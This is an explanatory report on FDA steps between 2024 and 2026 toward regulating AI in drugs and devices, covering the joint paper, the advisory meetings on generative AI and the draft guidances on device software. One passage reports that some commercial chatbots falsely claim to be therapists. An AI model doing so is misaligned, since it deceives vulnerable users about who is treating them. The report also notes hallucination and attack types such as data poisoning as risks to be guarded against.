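# FDA actions on artificial intelligence in medical products, March 2024 to January 2025

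## The FDA's powers over medical AI and its joint paper of March 2024

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs, biological products and medical devices companies may sell in the United States. Some companies build artificial intelligence (AI) models into devices, for instance software that marks suspicious areas on a scan. Others use AI models to produce evidence about a product that contains no AI, for instance by predicting which patients in a drug trial are at high risk of side effects. Between March 2024 and January 2025, the FDA took four public steps to explain how it planned to handle both uses: a joint paper by its medical product centers, an advisory meeting on generative AI devices, a draft guidance on AI-enabled device software and a draft guidance on AI-produced evidence about drugs. None of them created a binding rule. Over the same period, a task force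 at the FDA's parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), wrote a broader plan for AI in health.

The FDA (2026) has used the term "super intelligence" instead of "AI" in its new documents since 16 November 2026, under Executive Order 14434, but this report uses "AI".

### Centers, routes to market and guidance

Three centers and one office divide the FDA's work on medical products. The Center for Drug Evaluation and Research (CDER) oversees drugs, including many proteins such as monoclonal antibodies. The Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research (CBER) oversees vaccines, blood products, and cell and gene therapies. The Center for Devices and Radiological Health (CDRH) oversees devices, from thermometers to pacemakers. Software counts as a device if it does a device's job. For products that combine these categories, such as injector pens sold filled with a drug, the Office of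 Combination Products (OCP) decides which center takes the lead.

By August 2024 the FDA had authorized more than 950 devices with AI or machine learning, according to AdvaMed (2025), the device makers' trade association. Except for some low-risk types, a device needs the FDA's permission before sale, which the company requests in a marketing submission. The submission takes one of three routes, depending on the device's risk and whether a similar device is already on the market.

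Most devices that need a submission go through 510(k), named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise new kinds of questions about safety and effectiveness. The FDA then "clears" the device. If a new kind of device has no predicate and its risk is low or moderate, the company can make a De Novo request. Granting the request creates a new class of device with its own requirements, and competitors can later use the first product as their predicate. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval. The company cannot rely on a predicate for this and must supply its own scientific evidence, usually from clinical trials, that the device is reasonably safe and effective.

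All three routes suit a product that changes little after FDA review. A maker who changes a device significantly may have to file a new submission, and developers of AI models often want to change them. *FDA: Artificial Intelligence & Medical Products*, a briefing from AHIMA, the association of health information professionals, cites the FDA's statement that it did not think device regulation was designed for adaptive AI. Congress eased this problem in December 2022 by writing the predetermined change control plan (PCCP) into the statute. The FDA authorizes the plan together with the device, and the maker may then carry out the listed changes without a new submission. King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes White Paper on Artificial Intelligence & Medical Products* (2024), a law firm's alert to clients, traces the provision to section 3308 of the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of 2022.

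The statute and the FDA's regulations both bind companies. The agency normally has to propose a regulation, open it to public comment and publish it in final form. Guidance is weaker because it gives only the FDA's recommendations on how to meet the law, and a company may choose another way that also meets it. Draft guidance is weaker still, since the FDA issues it to collect comments and does not ask anyone to implement it. In HHS's public guidance database, the entry for the FDA's draft on drugs, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence To Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), carries a disclaimer that its contents "lack the force and effect of law". Companies still read guidance closely to learn what FDA reviewers are likely to ask for.

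### Training, tuning and test data, and data drift

Many of those questions concern the data behind a model. Developers build a model from examples called training data, then use further examples, called tuning data, to choose among versions of it. (Machine-learning researchers usually call tuning data "validation data", but "validation" has another meaning in device regulation.) Developers keep test data separate from both so that they can evaluate the finished model independently.

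Suppose a company wants software that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays. It trains a model on 50,000 images from four hospitals, compares ten versions on another 5,000, and tests the best one on 3,000 images from a fifth hospital that was not involved in the earlier steps. Two years later, a customer buys new scanners that produce sharper images. The software has not changed, but the images now differ from its training data, which is called data drift, and it may miss cases it would have caught before. A good test result before sale does not protect against data drift, which is one reason the FDA prefers to oversee devices throughout the total product lifecycle, from design through testing and sale to use in practice.

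### Executive Order 14110 and the health department's plan

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on AI across the federal government, on 30 October 2023. Section 8(b) gave the Secretary of HHS 90 days to establish an HHS AI Task Force, in consultation with the Secretaries of Defense and Veterans Affairs (Federal Register, 2023). The task force then had 365 days to develop a strategic plan for the responsible use of AI in health and human services, with policies and frameworks "possibly including regulatory action". The plan was to cover research, drug and device safety, the delivery and financing of care, and public health. The task force was to identify guidance and resources in areas including the monitoring of AI tools in real use, the use of representative data to develop new models, and documentation that helps a hospital judge whether a tool is safe in its own setting.

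Biden separately gave the Secretary, not the task force, 365 days from the order to develop a strategy for regulating AI in drug development. At a minimum, the strategy had to set out objectives and principles for each phase of drug development, identify where new rules, guidance or legislation might be necessary, and assess the money and staff available. The Secretary also had 180 days to have parts of the department develop a strategy for judging the quality of AI tools in health, before and after they reach the market, and a year to set up a safety program to record clinical errors caused by AI. Section 8(b) contains no instruction to the FDA by name.

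HHS published the task force's work on 10 January 2025 as the *Strategic Plan for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health, Human Services* (2025). The plan is more than 190 pages long, and one of its seven chapters covers the development, safety and effectiveness of medical products. HHS states in a disclaimer at the front that the plan is not a guidance document and does not change or interpret any requirement under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act or the FDA's regulations. The American Hospital Association (2025) therefore told its members to expect "no immediate regulatory impact".

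Much of the plan's language is tentative. In the medical research chapter, for example, many priorities begin with "explore" or "consider". The firmer entries in that chapter mostly describe work already under way. One is PRECISE-AI, a program through which the department's research agency, ARPA-H, funds technology to detect when an AI tool in clinical use no longer aligns with its training data and to correct it automatically. Another is a virtual laboratory where the FDA and the Department of Veterans Affairs planned to test medical AI applications.

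DLA Piper's *HHS releases AI Strategic Plan* (2025) notes that HHS released the plan ten days before a change of administration. On 20 January 2025 President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. Three days later he ordered officials to review all agency actions taken under it, and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy of American dominance in AI. Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Health Care* (2025) describes the change as a shift in focus from risk mitigation to rapid development and use. HHS published a new AI strategy in December 2025. Revoking the order did not affect the FDA's powers over drugs and devices, because those come from statutes.

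### What the centers promised in March 2024

CDER, CBER, CDRH and OCP published their joint paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Medical Products*, on 15 March 2024, less than five months after Biden signed the order. The FDA said in a bulletin that day that the paper would "further align and streamline" the agency's work on AI. The announcement, which Imaging Technology News reprinted, described the paper as a complement to the FDA's January 2021 action plan for AI in device software. The new paper also covered drugs and biological products.

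King & Spalding's lawyers thought that the joint paper "appears to be" the FDA's preliminary response to Executive Order 14110, and they noted that the centers had adopted the order's definition of AI. The timing and vocabulary make that a reasonable guess, but they do not make the paper a product of the HHS task force, and the FDA describes different origins. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, an FDA web page about CDER's work, the paper drew on sources including more than 800 comments on a May 2023 discussion paper and the center's experience with over 500 submissions that had AI components.

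The centers observed that an AI model needs management through its whole life. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence & Medical Products* (2024) lists the stages as ideation and design, acquiring and preparing data, developing and evaluating the model, deployment, monitoring, and maintenance. The centers therefore concluded that they needed a risk-based framework, with common principles that they could adapt to each kind of product. They explained in a footnote that adaptation matters because AI may help to develop a drug, but the drug itself will generally contain none, whereas a device may run on AI. Faegre Drinker's *FDA Publishes New Artificial Intelligence & Medical Products White Paper* (2024) called this distinction "at once, patently obvious and unexpectedly clarifying", and the FDA later followed it by issuing separate draft guidances for devices and drugs. The FDA's approach to drugs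 remained unclear, however. Eglovitch's *Experts call on FDA to provide greater clarity* (2025) reported that experts at a conference in December 2025 were still asking the FDA how it would regulate AI that companies use to develop or manufacture a product but do not put into it.

The plans fell under four areas of focus. Under collaboration, the centers promised to ask developers, patient groups, academics and foreign regulators for their views on transparency, explainability, governance, bias, cybersecurity and quality assurance. They did not explain how they would collect these views, but King & Spalding expected the usual public workshops and comment periods. The centers would also support education on the responsible use of AI for patients, health professionals and industry, and work with regulators abroad on common standards. Some collaboration had already begun. Covington (2024) noted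 that Troy Tazbaz, the director of the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, had recently joined the board of the Coalition for Health AI, alongside people from industry, universities and medical centers.

To develop regulatory approaches that support innovation, the centers planned to monitor trends in AI so that they could adapt their review of submissions in good time. They would support research into methods for evaluating algorithms, finding and reducing bias, and checking that a model stays reliable when clinical inputs change (data drift). They also said they would build on existing programs, such as CDER's initiative on advanced manufacturing, and issue three guidances.

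The centers' work on standards and best practices started from ten principles for good machine learning practice that the FDA had written with the Canadian and British regulators in October 2021. The centers wanted to add best practices for documenting that training and test data are fit for use, which includes adequately representing the patients the product is meant for. They also promised similar work on long-term monitoring of safety and performance, and a framework for assuring the quality of AI tools.

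The last area was research through demonstration projects. Some would show where bias can enter the development of a model and how to address it. Others would examine health inequities connected with AI, drawing on the diversity, equity and inclusion efforts of the time, or would support continued monitoring of AI tools. This was the least firm of the commitments. Greenberg Traurig's *US FDA to Develop Regulatory Scheme for AI in Medical Products* pointed out that the projects were subject to available resources and that the FDA had given no timeline for funding them. The agency revised the paper in February 2025, the month after the change of administration, but CDER's web page doesn't describe what changed.

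The three guidances are the part of the paper that anyone can check against a calendar:

- The final guidance on change control plans for AI-enabled device software was out by 3 December 2024, when RAPS, the society of regulatory affairs professionals, reported on it.
- The FDA announced the draft guidance on the lifecycle management of AI-enabled device software, and on marketing submissions for it, on 6 January 2025.
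- The draft guidance on AI in support of regulatory decisions about drugs and biological products has an issue date of 7 January 2025 in the HHS database.

All three documents were slightly late. CDRH had listed the two device documents for fiscal year 2024, which ended that September. CDER had the drug draft on its agenda for calendar year 2024 and missed that deadline by a week.

### How readers received the paper

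Most of the published responses came from law firms writing for companies that the FDA regulates, and they agreed that the paper changed nothing for the moment. Faegre Drinker found no new statement of the FDA's position in it. King & Spalding found no specific regulatory or policy detail on how the agency would pursue its four areas, and Covington placed the paper in a series of "informal statements". The firms mainly took a timetable from it. McDermott Will & Emery, in *FDA Charts Course for Regulating AI Used in Medical Products*, read it as a clear signal that more guidance was coming, and several firms advised clients to prepare comments. The timetable was not really new, because CDER and CDRH had already put the three guidances on their published agendas, as King & Spalding's footnotes show.

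The firms were more interested in the list of authors. McDermott Will & Emery took OCP's inclusion to mean that the FDA knew it would have to coordinate the jurisdictions of the three centers. Faegre Drinker suggested that the choice between the drug and biologics centers and the device center might be the most important issue in the FDA's oversight of AI. It also noted that the paper appeared two days after the European Parliament approved the EU's AI Act, and saw competition with foreign regulators as a motive. Both firms were making informed guesses from the title page and the date. Covington's lawyers raised a more practical difficulty, the overlap with other regulators. In January 2024, the HHS office responsible for health information technology had issued a final rule with requirements for AI that supports clinical decisions through health records. Some of that software may also be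 a medical device, in which case its developers would have to meet the FDA's requirements as well.

Responses from outside the law firms were friendlier and more specific about what was missing. The longest was *FDA's Collaborative Approach to Promoting Responsible AI in Medical Products*, from the Alliance for AI in Healthcare, an industry group. Two law-firm lawyers contributed to it, along with executives of health and technology companies. The alliance called the FDA's paper a strong step and made three requests. One was that the agency consult the companies AI was bringing to it for the first time, as well as the established firms it already knew. Another was that it not "reinvent the wheel" on bias and hallucination, since companies and universities already had projects on both.

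Third, the alliance asked for more data on patients' social circumstances and from the people who care for them. As an example of the need, it described a risk-prediction program, applied to millions of people, that had failed to identify Black patients with more chronic illnesses as needing extra care. The program relied on past health spending, which was distorted by unequal access to care. More data of the same kind would not have fixed the error, because the problem was using spending as a stand-in for need.

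## The November 2024 advisory meeting on generative AI devices

In March 2024 the FDA's centers promised to ask outsiders for their views on AI. The device center, CDRH, asked for views on generative AI (GenAI) at a public meeting in Gaithersburg, Maryland, on 20 and 21 November 2024. GenAI models imitate the structure of their input data to produce new text, images, audio or other content. The meeting was the first for the Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts that the FDA had recently set up. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting Announcement* (2024), the agency generally follows the recommendations of such committees but does not have to.

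Ami Bhatt, the chief innovation officer of the American College of Cardiology, chaired the committee, and Diana Miller of the device maker Medtronic represented industry. The FDA's official agenda, *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting* (2024), lists speakers from GE HealthCare, Google, the hospital company HCA Healthcare, several universities and a large radiology practice. A patient advocate, Grace Cordovano, also spoke.

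Robert Califf, then the FDA's commissioner, told the committee that health care needed systems for validating AI in real use, and he worried about people putting financial returns ahead of patients' outcomes. Michelle Tarver, the director of CDRH, hoped that AI devices would help patients in rural and poorly resourced areas. Troy Tazbaz, who led the center's digital health work, argued for overseeing generative AI through the total product lifecycle, according to the FDA's *Summary Minutes for Day 1* (2024).

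### Why generative AI strains device review

In its questions to the committee, the FDA (2024) defined a GenAI-enabled device as a medical device in which GenAI is "integral to the device's output or functionality". Software that only helps a clinic with administration falls outside the definition because it is probably not a medical device.

In its background paper, *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), the FDA explained the difficulties it faces with generative AI. A model can give different outputs for the same input, and a slight rewording of a request can change the answer. Nobody can test every request a user might type. The model may also "hallucinate", producing false content that can look authentic.

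Both traits make a device's intended use less clear, and the FDA needs to know that use before deciding how strictly to regulate the device. For example, software meant to summarize a consultation might add a diagnosis that the doctor never raised.

Many products also depend on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that usually belongs to another company. The device maker may know little about the model's training data or design, and the model's owner may change it. The FDA compared this to building a device with off-the-shelf software, where the maker gives up control of the software but remains responsible for the device's safety. The agency had never authorized an "unlocked" AI device, whose model continues to learn in use.

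The background paper describes a hypothetical app for people who want to take a herb and a drug together. The user enters both names, and the app reports any interactions found in the literature. The FDA considers an ordinary app of this kind low risk and generally does not enforce device requirements against it. A GenAI version built for the same purpose could invent an interaction. It could also recommend a different herb and drug as treatment, which the FDA would count as a new device function, even if the developer intended only a reference tool.

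GenAI also complicates the 510(k) route. The FDA thought a GenAI device would probably raise different questions of safety and effectiveness than a non-generative predicate, even if both had the same intended use. Jessica Paulsen, a CDRH official, told the committee that the agency might use the De Novo route instead and attach monitoring requirements.

### Evaluation before sale

The FDA's first questions to the committee were about what a company should show before selling a device. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024), members wanted a marketing submission to describe the device's specific uses, the care setting, the expertise its users need and whether a person will check its output. They also asked for the size and makeup of the datasets, any limits on what users can enter or the device can produce, and the known ways it fails. A standard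 data sheet, or "model card", could hold much of this.

For a diagnostic device, the company would report the usual measures of accuracy, such as sensitivity and specificity. The committee added hallucination rates, the severity of errors, the repeatability of results, and performance in different populations, but did not set a pass mark for any of its measures. It recognized that a company using someone else's foundation model might struggle to supply some of this information, so it asked for details of the model's training data "to the extent possible" and a plan for monitoring after sale. That plan matters more when the company knows less about the foundation model.

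Aldo Badano of CDRH described three methods for measuring the quality of free text, each with a drawback. Standard test datasets allow large comparisons, but developers may fit their models too closely to them. Expert reviewers understand the clinical context but are expensive and subjective. A second AI model can grade the text automatically, but people have to supervise it carefully.

Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard said that common scores for comparing texts fail to capture medical context. For instance, "fracture" and "no fracture" differ by only one word. Rajpurkar's team had developed measures that account for negation and anatomy. Dale Webster of Google expected the field to agree soon on a few measures for the most important uses, but to take much longer to do so for GenAI as a whole.

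### Managing risk

The second question was what new uses GenAI had made possible and what controls they needed. The committee noted that earlier AI devices were largely deterministic, whereas GenAI is probabilistic and can sound human, which may lead people to rely on it too much. Members considered it essential to have a trained person in the loop. They also wanted each site to validate a device clinically, since training clinicians would not be enough to ensure safety.

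The best evidence on human review came from Nina Kottler of Radiology Partners, whose figures are in the FDA's *Summary Minutes for Day 2* (2024). A panel of radiologists checked 3,000 reports for errors that could affect a patient's care and found them in 4.8% of the AI-drafted impressions. The rate fell to 1% after radiologists edited the drafts, though the figure is 0.5% elsewhere in the minutes.

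Kottler's reviewers were specialists doing their usual work, so the result may not apply to a patient or a general practitioner reading the same draft. Thomas Maddox, a committee member, asked what error rate would be acceptable in primary care or emergency departments, where AI might work with less supervision. Kottler did not give a number but ruled out errors that significantly affect patients' outcomes.

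The committee officially advised that manufacturers, health systems and clinicians share responsibility, but RAPS reported that members debated who should be accountable. Some questioned whether the FDA should be involved at all, since it does not regulate the practice of medicine. Peter Elkin of the University at Buffalo thought local governance probably mattered more than national because "value sets are often local". Sonja Fulmer of the FDA pointed out that the agency's authority covers manufacturers. It could therefore influence hospitals only indirectly, for example through the conditions it sets for a device.

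### Monitoring after sale

On the third group of questions, the committee advised automating as much monitoring as possible. Automated systems would track how people use a device, detect data drift and hallucinations, and record any harm that follows. Hospitals could compare their own data with the training data and count how often clinicians correct the output. The committee also discussed a trial period at limited scale before wide release, which one member, Steven Posnack, had raised as a "prescale" phase. For foundation models about which little information is available, it recommended finding ways to reduce the uncertainty and called for new tools, without specifying any.

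Several exchanges that day exposed practical problems:

- Keith Dreyer of Mass General Brigham wanted less reliance on comparative studies and more continuous checking at each hospital. Apurv Soni, a member, objected that someone still has to find out whether a tool improves care, and suggested studying natural experiments.
- Maddox warned that small and rural hospitals lack the data systems for heavy monitoring and could lose access to AI tools. Elkin replied that regional data exchanges and federal projects might take over some of the work.
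- Elkin doubted that one clinician's correction of an AI draft shows what the right answer was. Dreyer agreed that some fields would need to measure patients' outcomes.
- Thomas Radman asked whether poor results at one hospital should lead to a full recall. Dreyer suggested giving hospitals that deploy AI duties of their own.

Cordovano wanted patients to take part in the monitoring too. They would see the AI outputs that inform their care and have a formal way to report errors.

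### Calls for stricter rules and for flexibility

Robert Steinbrook of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, asked the FDA to presume that some GenAI devices belong in Class III, the highest-risk class, or to create new and more rigorous routes to market. He also called for disclosure whenever a product uses GenAI, training data that represent the patients it serves, and strong monitoring after sale. The minutes record no reply from committee members to the Class III proposal. The official advice was milder and followed the FDA's existing approach, under which the evidence should match the device's risk.

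Christopher Longhurst of UC San Diego came closer to Steinbrook's position, asking whether the 510(k) route was adequate for AI and whether the FDA needed more power to require outcome data. Frederick Chen of the American Medical Association also wanted robust validation and monitoring, and urged developers to disclose their data sources, training methods and known biases.

Industry speakers preferred to adapt the existing system. Parminder Bhatia of GE HealthCare said that change control plans already let manufacturers update devices quickly without weakening the standards. Yujan Shrestha of Innolitics, a consultancy, proposed that companies test their devices continuously after sale in exchange for lighter requirements before sale. The committee did not adopt this proposal in its advice and instead called for substantial evidence at both stages.

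Stakeholders still disagreed in written comments after the meeting. The trade association AdvaMed argued that the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology thought the agency had to update its routes to market (Al-Faruque, 2025).

### The 2025 meeting on mental health

The committee's second meeting, on 6 November 2025, covered GenAI devices for mental health. The FDA asked members to consider a hypothetical device that used a large language model, the type of GenAI behind chatbots, to treat major depressive disorder. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Guidance From the Digital Health Advisory Committee on AI Considerations* lists the issues to settle before sale, including whether the device would supplement other treatment or stand alone, how to design randomized trials, and how soon patients should benefit.

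Some of the experts' concerns involved general-purpose chatbots, which the FDA does not currently regulate as devices. According to MedTech Dive, a trade news site, William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University told the meeting that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. Agnew also cited a study in which nearly a quarter of people who used large language models had used one for mental health.

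### The discussion paper of August 2026

On 18 August 2026 CDRH published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. The FDA warns on the paper's web page that it is neither draft nor final guidance. The agency took no position on whether the ideas in the paper would need new legal powers. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counted 26 questions for the public, including some about AI agents.

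The FDA suggested judging a device's risk by how independently it acts, from providing information to taking action by itself, and by how much harm a wrong output could do. A tool that summarizes articles for a pharmacist would score low on independence, while one that adjusted insulin doses without human approval would score high on both measures. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on drugs uses a similar pair, model influence and decision consequence. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that devices for patients may need tighter controls, because patients are less likely to recognize a mistake.

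To evaluate GenAI devices before sale, the FDA drew on the way medicine assesses doctors. No exam covers every patient a doctor will meet, so the profession combines exams with supervision and public reporting. The FDA likewise could never test every input and output, so it proposed testing a device's competence against benchmarks. At the 2024 meeting, Rajpurkar had already pointed out a weakness in this approach when he described a gap between how models perform on medical exams and how they perform with real patients. The value of a competency test would depend on how closely its tasks resemble the device's actual work.

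Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* describes three options for monitoring devices after sale: repeating the original benchmarks, having independent clinicians review samples of real inputs and outputs, and watching for drift. The FDA asked whether AI agents could do some of the supervision, and what should happen when the owner of a foundation model updates it. It also suggested that these owners could voluntarily file confidential information about their models with the agency.

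The agency then asked whether it might accept more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards, as Shrestha had proposed in 2024. Patients could get useful devices sooner, but they would bear more of the risk while the evidence came in. The 2024 testimony gives some reason for caution. Dreyer said many AI devices already on the market lacked sufficient oversight in real use, and Webster explained that checking GenAI's output requires human judgment, which makes large-scale monitoring slow and costly.

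*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported that patients, health care providers and device companies sent the FDA hundreds of comments. Responsibility for the devices was again in dispute. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that provider groups wanted technology companies to answer for the devices' safety and performance because, the groups argued, the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The 2024 committee had given hospitals and clinicians a share of that responsibility.

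The same groups had already disagreed over an earlier FDA request about monitoring AI devices in general. MedTech Dive reported that patients asked for stronger reporting after devices are sold, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the reporting, and device companies opposed new requirements.

HHS said that the discussion paper would inform future guidance on GenAI. Meanwhile, many companies are sticking to products that the FDA does not regulate, such as administrative tools. The lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman told MedTech Dive that no one really wants to be the test case.

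### Whether the FDA has authorized a GenAI device

At the 2024 meeting, Paulsen said none of the 950 AI-enabled devices the FDA had authorized used generative AI. In September 2026, an HHS spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the total had passed 1,500 and still included no devices that used generative AI.

That is hard to reconcile with UpDoc's June 2026 announcement that the FDA had cleared its software, which the company described as the first medical device software to use large language models that patients interact with directly. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) found the 510(k) clearance, dated 23 December 2025, in the FDA's database. It covers a prescription product that helps adults manage insulin.

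The product's design may explain the discrepancy. According to IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device*, a conversational component collects the patient's glucose readings, meals and symptoms, and a separate component carries out dosing instructions set by a physician. If the FDA does not consider the conversational component integral to the device's function, UpDoc's software would fall outside the agency's definition of a GenAI-enabled device. This explanation is an inference from the design. The official count remained zero in September 2026.

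Other products are at earlier stages. The FDA has given breakthrough designation, which does not authorize sale, to several GenAI tools, including two that interpret chest X-rays and draft reports. It has also admitted GenAI products to a pilot program called TEMPO, which exempts participants from needing authorization before sale while they collect real-world data. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioral therapy by telephone through an AI voice agent.

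## The January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software

On 7 January 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance on what companies should include in a marketing submission for an AI-enabled device. On 4 December 2024, it had issued final guidance on one part of that submission, the predetermined change control plan (PCCP). A PCCP covers changes the company may later want to make to the device.

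### Change control plans

Without a PCCP, a maker must generally file a new marketing submission for any change that affects a device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. In the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the agency recommends that a plan contain:

- a description of modifications, which lists the specific changes and the performance the device should have after them;
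- a modification protocol, which explains how the maker will manage data, retrain the model, test it against criteria set in advance and release the update;
- an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will limit the risks.

For example, the maker of a pneumonia detector might have an authorized plan to retrain its model on images from new scanners, provided that the new version detects at least 90% of cases in an independent test. If the retrained model detects 92% and the maker has followed the protocol, it can release the update without asking the FDA again. The plan does not cover the release of a model that detects only 87%. It also does not cover a version that detects lung cancer as well, because that changes the intended use and was not among the planned changes.

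An authorized plan is more binding than the guidance that describes it. If a maker departs from the plan and sells the device, the device would generally be "adulterated" and "misbranded" under the statute, and the FDA could seize it or seek an injunction. A maker may skip planned changes or file a new submission for them instead.

Companies that had read the April 2023 draft found little surprising in the December text. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) found that the FDA had barely altered the eligible changes or the required components. The most noticeable difference was in the guidance's title, which now covered AI in general and not only machine learning.

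The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same title, three components, and routes to market. Its web page for the new version does not list the changes. Brown and Szewczyk described the same basic arrangement to their law firm's clients in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), so companies probably had little to relearn.

### What the FDA wants to know about a device

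The FDA's draft guidance of 7 January, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is more than 60 pages long. For each part of a marketing submission, the FDA explains why it wants the information, what a company should send and where to put it.

The device description should state that the device uses AI and explain what the AI does. It should also cover the inputs and outputs, the intended users, and how much of the work the device automates compared with current care. These users include the technicians who install the device and the administrators who decide how to deploy it. If a hospital can change a setting, such as the threshold for an alert, the company should say who may change it and how other users will know.

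Reviewers also want to see the user interface, for example in screenshots, sample reports or a recorded demonstration. The labeling should tell users in broad terms how the model works, what data the company used to develop and test it, how well it performed, and what its limits are. If the training data included only a few patients with a rare form of a disease, a doctor should know that when the device suggests that diagnosis. Even a simple data field such as "sex" can cause problems, because a hospital may record sex at birth while the manufacturer's data use self-reported sex.

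The company should then submit a risk management file covering the device's whole life, from installation onwards. The FDA emphasizes risks from missing or unclear information, since a user who does not understand an output may act on it wrongly or fail to notice the device has stopped working properly.

### Data and model development

The section on data is one of the longest, because the FDA regards the model as "part of the mechanism of action" of the device. Companies should describe how they collected, cleaned, labeled and stored both development and test data. They should also explain their reference standard, the best available evidence of each patient's true condition. If that evidence is clinicians' judgment, the FDA wants to know how many clinicians took part, how qualified they were and how much they disagreed.

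Much of this is meant to catch models that rely on shortcuts. If the photographs of melanomas in a training set include a ruler and the others do not, a model may learn to recognize rulers, and it will still pass its test if the test photographs have the same flaw. The FDA therefore recommends that test data generally come from different clinical sites than the development data, and that developers have no access to the test data. It suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate for clinical validation. Data from abroad are acceptable, but the company should explain how the patients and medical practice compare with those in the US.

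Companies may clean development data by removing errors and duplicates. They should process test data only as the finished device would, because any extra cleaning would make the test easier than real use.

The FDA wants companies to describe the model in enough detail for a competent AI practitioner to build an equivalent one. The description should include the architecture, the input features, the training methods and how the company chose any thresholds. If the company started from a pre-trained model, it should specify the dataset used to train that model and how it obtained the model.

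### Validation

A company has to show that the device performs well and that its intended users can operate and understand it. The right study depends on the device's role. For a largely autonomous device, the model's standalone accuracy may matter most. For software that helps a radiologist read scans, the FDA usually relies on reader studies, which compare doctors' performance with and without the software.

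The company should finalize its study protocol and statistical analysis in advance and should not adjust the model after seeing the test results. It should report the uncertainty of its main estimate as well as the estimate itself. For a diagnostic device, a success criterion might require the lower end of a 95% confidence interval to exceed a set threshold, which is stricter than requiring only the estimate to exceed it.

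The draft guidance discusses software that rejects poor-quality inputs. The FDA gives the example of two phone apps that use the same model to detect a skin disease, one of which rejects more photographs than the other. Many of the rejected photographs may be good pictures of difficult cases. The stricter app would then appear more accurate even though its model is no better. The FDA recommends reporting the share of rejected cases and repeating the analysis as if the model had got all of them wrong.

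### Why results by subgroup matter

Good overall performance can hide poor performance in some groups. The FDA therefore recommends reporting results separately by factors such as sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, clinical site and equipment.

In this invented example, a detector finds 180 of 200 cases of a disease, and 20 of those cases belong to one subgroup. The intervals, calculated by Wilson's method, give the range of true detection rates that fit the results reasonably well.

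| Patients with the disease | Cases found | Detection rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 180 of 200 | 90% | 85% to 93% |
| Subgroup | 16 of 20 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| Everyone else | 164 of 180 | 91% | 86% to 94% |

The subgroup result is a warning, but it does not establish that the detector works less well for these patients, because the result's interval includes 90%. If the detector worked equally well for everyone, chance alone would produce four or more misses among these 20 cases about one time in eight.

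The result doesn't establish equal performance either. A true rate of 65% would also fit the data, and a detector that missed a third of cases in this group might be unsafe for these patients. The 20 cases show little more than that a rate below 58% is unlikely. If the detector found 160 of 200 cases in the subgroup, the rate would still be 80%, but the interval would narrow to about 74% to 85%, and the shortfall would be hard to dismiss.

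Under the draft, a company needs enough patients for a statistically powered result in a subgroup only if it makes a specific performance claim about that subgroup. Otherwise it should try to include "reasonable numbers" of patients from the subgroup. This is a practical compromise, because powering a study for every combination of age, race and scanner would make many studies too large to run. But a company could follow the FDA's advice and still know very little about how its device performs in a small group.

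The FDA's fictitious example includes a subgroup too small to give a precise detection rate. The software in the example uses electrocardiograms to screen for "Disease X", and the company has tested it on 25,000 patients. Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients make up 0.3% of them, or 75 people. If 20% of those people have the disease, as in the study overall, the group's detection rate depends on about 15 patients, and its confidence interval would span roughly 35 percentage points. The FDA left the subgroup intervals blank in its example but told companies to include them in real submissions.

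### Monitoring after sale and cybersecurity

The FDA accepts that testing before sale may not control every risk, because patients, equipment and users' behavior change. A good monitoring plan would describe how the company will detect a drop in performance, look for causes such as data drift, correct the problem and tell users about it.

For most devices, however, submitting such a plan would be voluntary. The FDA generally does not require one in a 510(k) submission unless the rules for that type of device already do. It may require monitoring when it creates a new class of device through the De Novo route, or as a condition of premarket approval. All manufacturers must still report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, but they can report only problems that someone has noticed. The FDA points out that users may be less likely to notice a decline in performance when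 a device is highly automated.

The draft adds AI-specific threats to the FDA's existing cybersecurity guidance. An attacker might corrupt the training data (data poisoning), alter an input so that the model misclassifies it (model evasion), or extract private information from the model. The draft says companies should at least test the device with malformed inputs and try to break into it. Some defenses have drawbacks. For example, training a model to resist manipulated inputs can make it less accurate on ordinary ones, and the FDA wants companies to explain how they handled that trade-off.

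### The public summary, the model card and transparency

The FDA publishes a summary of most devices it authorizes. It recommends that the summary for an AI-enabled device describe the type of model, the development and test data, the demographics of the patients, the uncertainty of the results, and any plans for updates. Companies may leave out trade secrets.

Companies could organize this information in a model card, which they could also include in the labeling. The FDA's suggested card covers the device's identity, intended use, performance, limitations, risks, maintenance, and development. The FDA does not require companies to use a card or follow this format.

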